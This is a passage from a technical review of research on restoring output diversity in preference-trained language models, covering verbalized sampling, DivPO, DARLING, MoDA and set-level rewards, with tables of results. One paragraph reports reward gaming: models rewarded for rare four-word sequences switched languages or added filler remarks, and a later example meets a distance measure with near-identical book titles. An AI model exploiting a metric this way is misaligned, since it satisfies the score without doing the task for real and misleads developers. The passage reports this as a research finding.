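Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no further training. In verbalized sampling, the user asks for several answers with a probability for each, such as five jokes about coffee. A narrowed model tends to give its most typical joke when asked for one, but its most typical reply to a request for a distribution contains several jokes and ideally reflects the variety of the original model.

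On the poem task, the researchers followed a 70-billion-parameter model through its training. The base model's diversity score was 45.4%. After preference training, the score fell to 10.8% with an ordinary request but was about 30% with verbalized sampling, roughly two thirds of the original. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changing how a trained model is used can't repair the loss on its own, but they tested only one such change, switching off the model's reasoning. The verbalized sampling result suggests that a good part of the variety remains after training, and so does the finding in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that prompting raises measured diversity.

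How much the probabilities themselves add is less clear. People rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer at a time | A plain list | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the improvement came from asking for a list, but for stories a plain list barely helped, and the improvement seems to have come from the probabilities. On simple questions, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling had no advantage over a plain request for all the answers. After 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request had covered 93% of the possible answers, compared with 78% for the original verbalized sampling prompt.

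An automatic judge rated the poems about as highly as those from other methods, although smaller models did somewhat worse with the more complicated prompt. The extra variety was also useful for training other models. Zhang and colleagues generated sets of 1,000 mathematics problems with different prompts and trained small models on them. Without this training, the models' average accuracy was 32.8%. Training on problems requested one at a time, which were repetitive, lowered it to 30.6%, while training on problems requested as lists raised it to 34.3% and training on those from verbalized sampling raised it to 36.1%.

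### Rewarding rare good outputs

Developers can also change what training rewards. Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) alters a common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one response over another. DPO usually favours the highest-scoring response in a pool and rejects the lowest-scoring one. DivPO instead favours the most unusual response among those with scores near the top, and rejects the most ordinary one among those near the bottom. A response can count as unusual if it has a low probability under the model or contains rare words.

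Lanchantin and colleagues first asked a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to invent people, each with a first name, a city of birth and a job. They generated 10,000 people per model and measured the share of attributes that were distinct. The share was 24% for the original model, 9% after ordinary DPO and 54% after DivPO, when both methods generated new training pairs during training. A reward model rated the quality of the valid outputs about the same for all three models.

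Stories showed more of a trade-off between variety and reward. At a cautious setting, DivPO's stories had 4% more distinct words than DPO's and a 1% lower reward score. At the most permissive setting, they had 30% more distinct words and a 7% lower reward score.

DARLING (Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning), the method that Li and colleagues propose, multiplies two numbers:

reward = quality × share of the other outputs in the group that differ in meaning.

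A classifier trained on human labels decides which outputs differ. In the group with six copies of A and two of B, each A differs from two of the other seven outputs and each B from six. Multiplying these shares by a quality of 5 gives each A a reward of 1.4 and each B a reward of 4.3, so training now makes B more likely. Unusual gibberish still gets a low reward because its quality is low. But the method can reward only what the model already writes, and headline C would appear in only about one in thirteen groups of eight.

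Li and colleagues trained the same Llama model on 10,000 prompts from real conversations. They used GPT-4o to compare the quality of its answers with another model's, and *NoveltyBench* to measure their variety.

| Training | Win rate | Different answers in ten |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 31.9% | 5.3 |
| GRPO, quality only | 48.7% | 2.1 |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 52.6% | 2.3 |
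| GRPO with more reward for unlikely outputs | 45.6% | 3.5 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 4.3 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.5 |

DARLING scored highest on both measures. Like the third row, though, it leaves out the division by the standard deviation, so that row is the fairest baseline for quality. Against it, DARLING's lead in quality is less than three points, and on a separate creative writing test the lead was 0.7 points (68.8% against 68.1%). The gain in variety is much clearer. In competition mathematics, where quality means a correct answer, DARLING raised the chance that one attempt succeeds by 2 to 4 percentage points over GRPO, and the chance that at least one of 128 attempts succeeds by 8 to 10 points.

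The measure of difference matters because models learn to exploit it. When models working on mathematics were rewarded for unusual four-word sequences instead of different meanings, they often switched languages or added remarks about how hard the problem was. Their accuracy on a single attempt fell slightly below that of models trained with ordinary GRPO.

### A 2026 successor

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces MoDA, which gives one model six numbered roles through instructions such as "You are role 3". Each role answers the same prompt. An answer receives a diversity reward for its distance from the most similar of the other five, but only if its quality passes a threshold based on the starting model's answers to that prompt. Training also rewards quality separately and penalises excessive length, the wrong language and bad formatting.

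The paper compares MoDA with new runs of the two earlier methods on Qwen3-8B, with the model's reasoning switched off. Distance is the average over four open-ended tasks, and accuracy is the average over seven standard tests.

| Training | Distance between answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.16 | 62.9% |
| DivPO | 0.27 | 66.2% |
| DARLING, same training data as MoDA | 0.31 | 57.9% |
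| MoDA | 0.42 | 73.2% |

More than four fifths of MoDA's gain in accuracy came from two multiple-choice tests on which the original model had done badly. With reasoning switched on, the gain shrank to one point. Quality also fell on some open-ended tasks. On *NoveltyBench*, the reasoning version's distance score tripled, but its quality score dropped from 4.9 to 3.4. DARLING did well in the original study but lost accuracy here, which suggests that the results of these methods depend a lot on the model and training data.

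One of the paper's examples shows how a model can satisfy a distance measure without being especially inventive. The prompt asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books. The original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. MoDA's six roles named six different books, but four had similar titles: *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*.

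### Scoring a set instead of an output

DARLING and MoDA still give each output its own score, although that score depends on the rest of the group. Other methods score the whole set. Suppose the reward is the number of different good headlines in a set of four. The average reward would be 1.8 for the uneven model, 1 for a model that writes only A, and 2.7 for a model that matches the good writers.

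The program must then assign credit to each output. In *Poly-EPO* (2026), every output in the set gets the same credit. A set with three copies of A and one of B scores 2, and all four headlines share equally in the credit. B still benefits over many sets, because sets that contain B tend to score higher. *SetPO* (2026) instead credits each output with the amount the set's score would fall without it. Removing one copy of A leaves the score at 2, whereas removing B lowers it to 1, so B gets all the credit. The paper reports higher accuracy than strong baselines on reasoning tasks, with the variety of solutions preserved.

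A model can also learn to list several answers in one response. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) rewards a model for the number of listed answers that belong to a known set of correct ones. This suits questions with a complete answer key, which headlines don't have. For role-play, which also has no answer key, *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) combines preferences between pairs of responses with a reward for variety within a group of responses. With this method, the groups formed 30% more clusters on average.

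Another option is to divide the reward by the output's probability, as *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes. A headline with a quality score of 5 gets a reward of about 7 if the model writes it 70% of the time, and 500 if it writes it 1% of the time. Training then makes each output's probability proportional to its quality, so equally good headlines become equally common. But in open-ended writing, bad texts vastly outnumber good ones, so this could work only if bad texts got almost no reward.

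*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats variety as a sensible response to not knowing what the user wants. If half of all readers want a pun and half want a plain headline, a single headline of either kind satisfies only half of them, but a pair with one of each gives every reader one they want. The set then becomes varied without a separate bonus for diversity or a chosen measure of difference. The developer must instead describe what users might want, which may be just as hard.

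### When one good answer is enough

Many users want one good answer and may accept less variety if quality improves. The Olmo 3 results support this view. In creative writing, both trained lines lost about 63% of the base model's variety, but an automatic judge rated their stories above the base model's more than 97% of the time. Models that skipped the first two stages kept nearly all the variety but won only about half of their comparisons. On school mathematics problems, the Think model was right on a single attempt 93% of the time, compared with 56% for the base model.

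Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, so losing it did no harm. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct solutions to one set of programming problems, just 38% of the drop in variety remained. On a test of following instructions, 83% remained, so there the models had mostly lost good answers.

A base model is easy to outperform, though, because it hasn't been trained to follow instructions. Outperforming it doesn't show that better stories require less variety, and the conservative version of DivPO gained some variety with almost no loss of quality. The narrower model is also less useful to someone who can check many attempts. Every Olmo 3 version solved 94% to 97% of the school mathematics problems within 16 attempts.

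With MoDA, a developer can make the choice for each prompt. A question about Einstein's birthday has one answer, so the developer leaves out the role and gets a single ordinary reply. For brainstorming, the same model can answer in all six roles.
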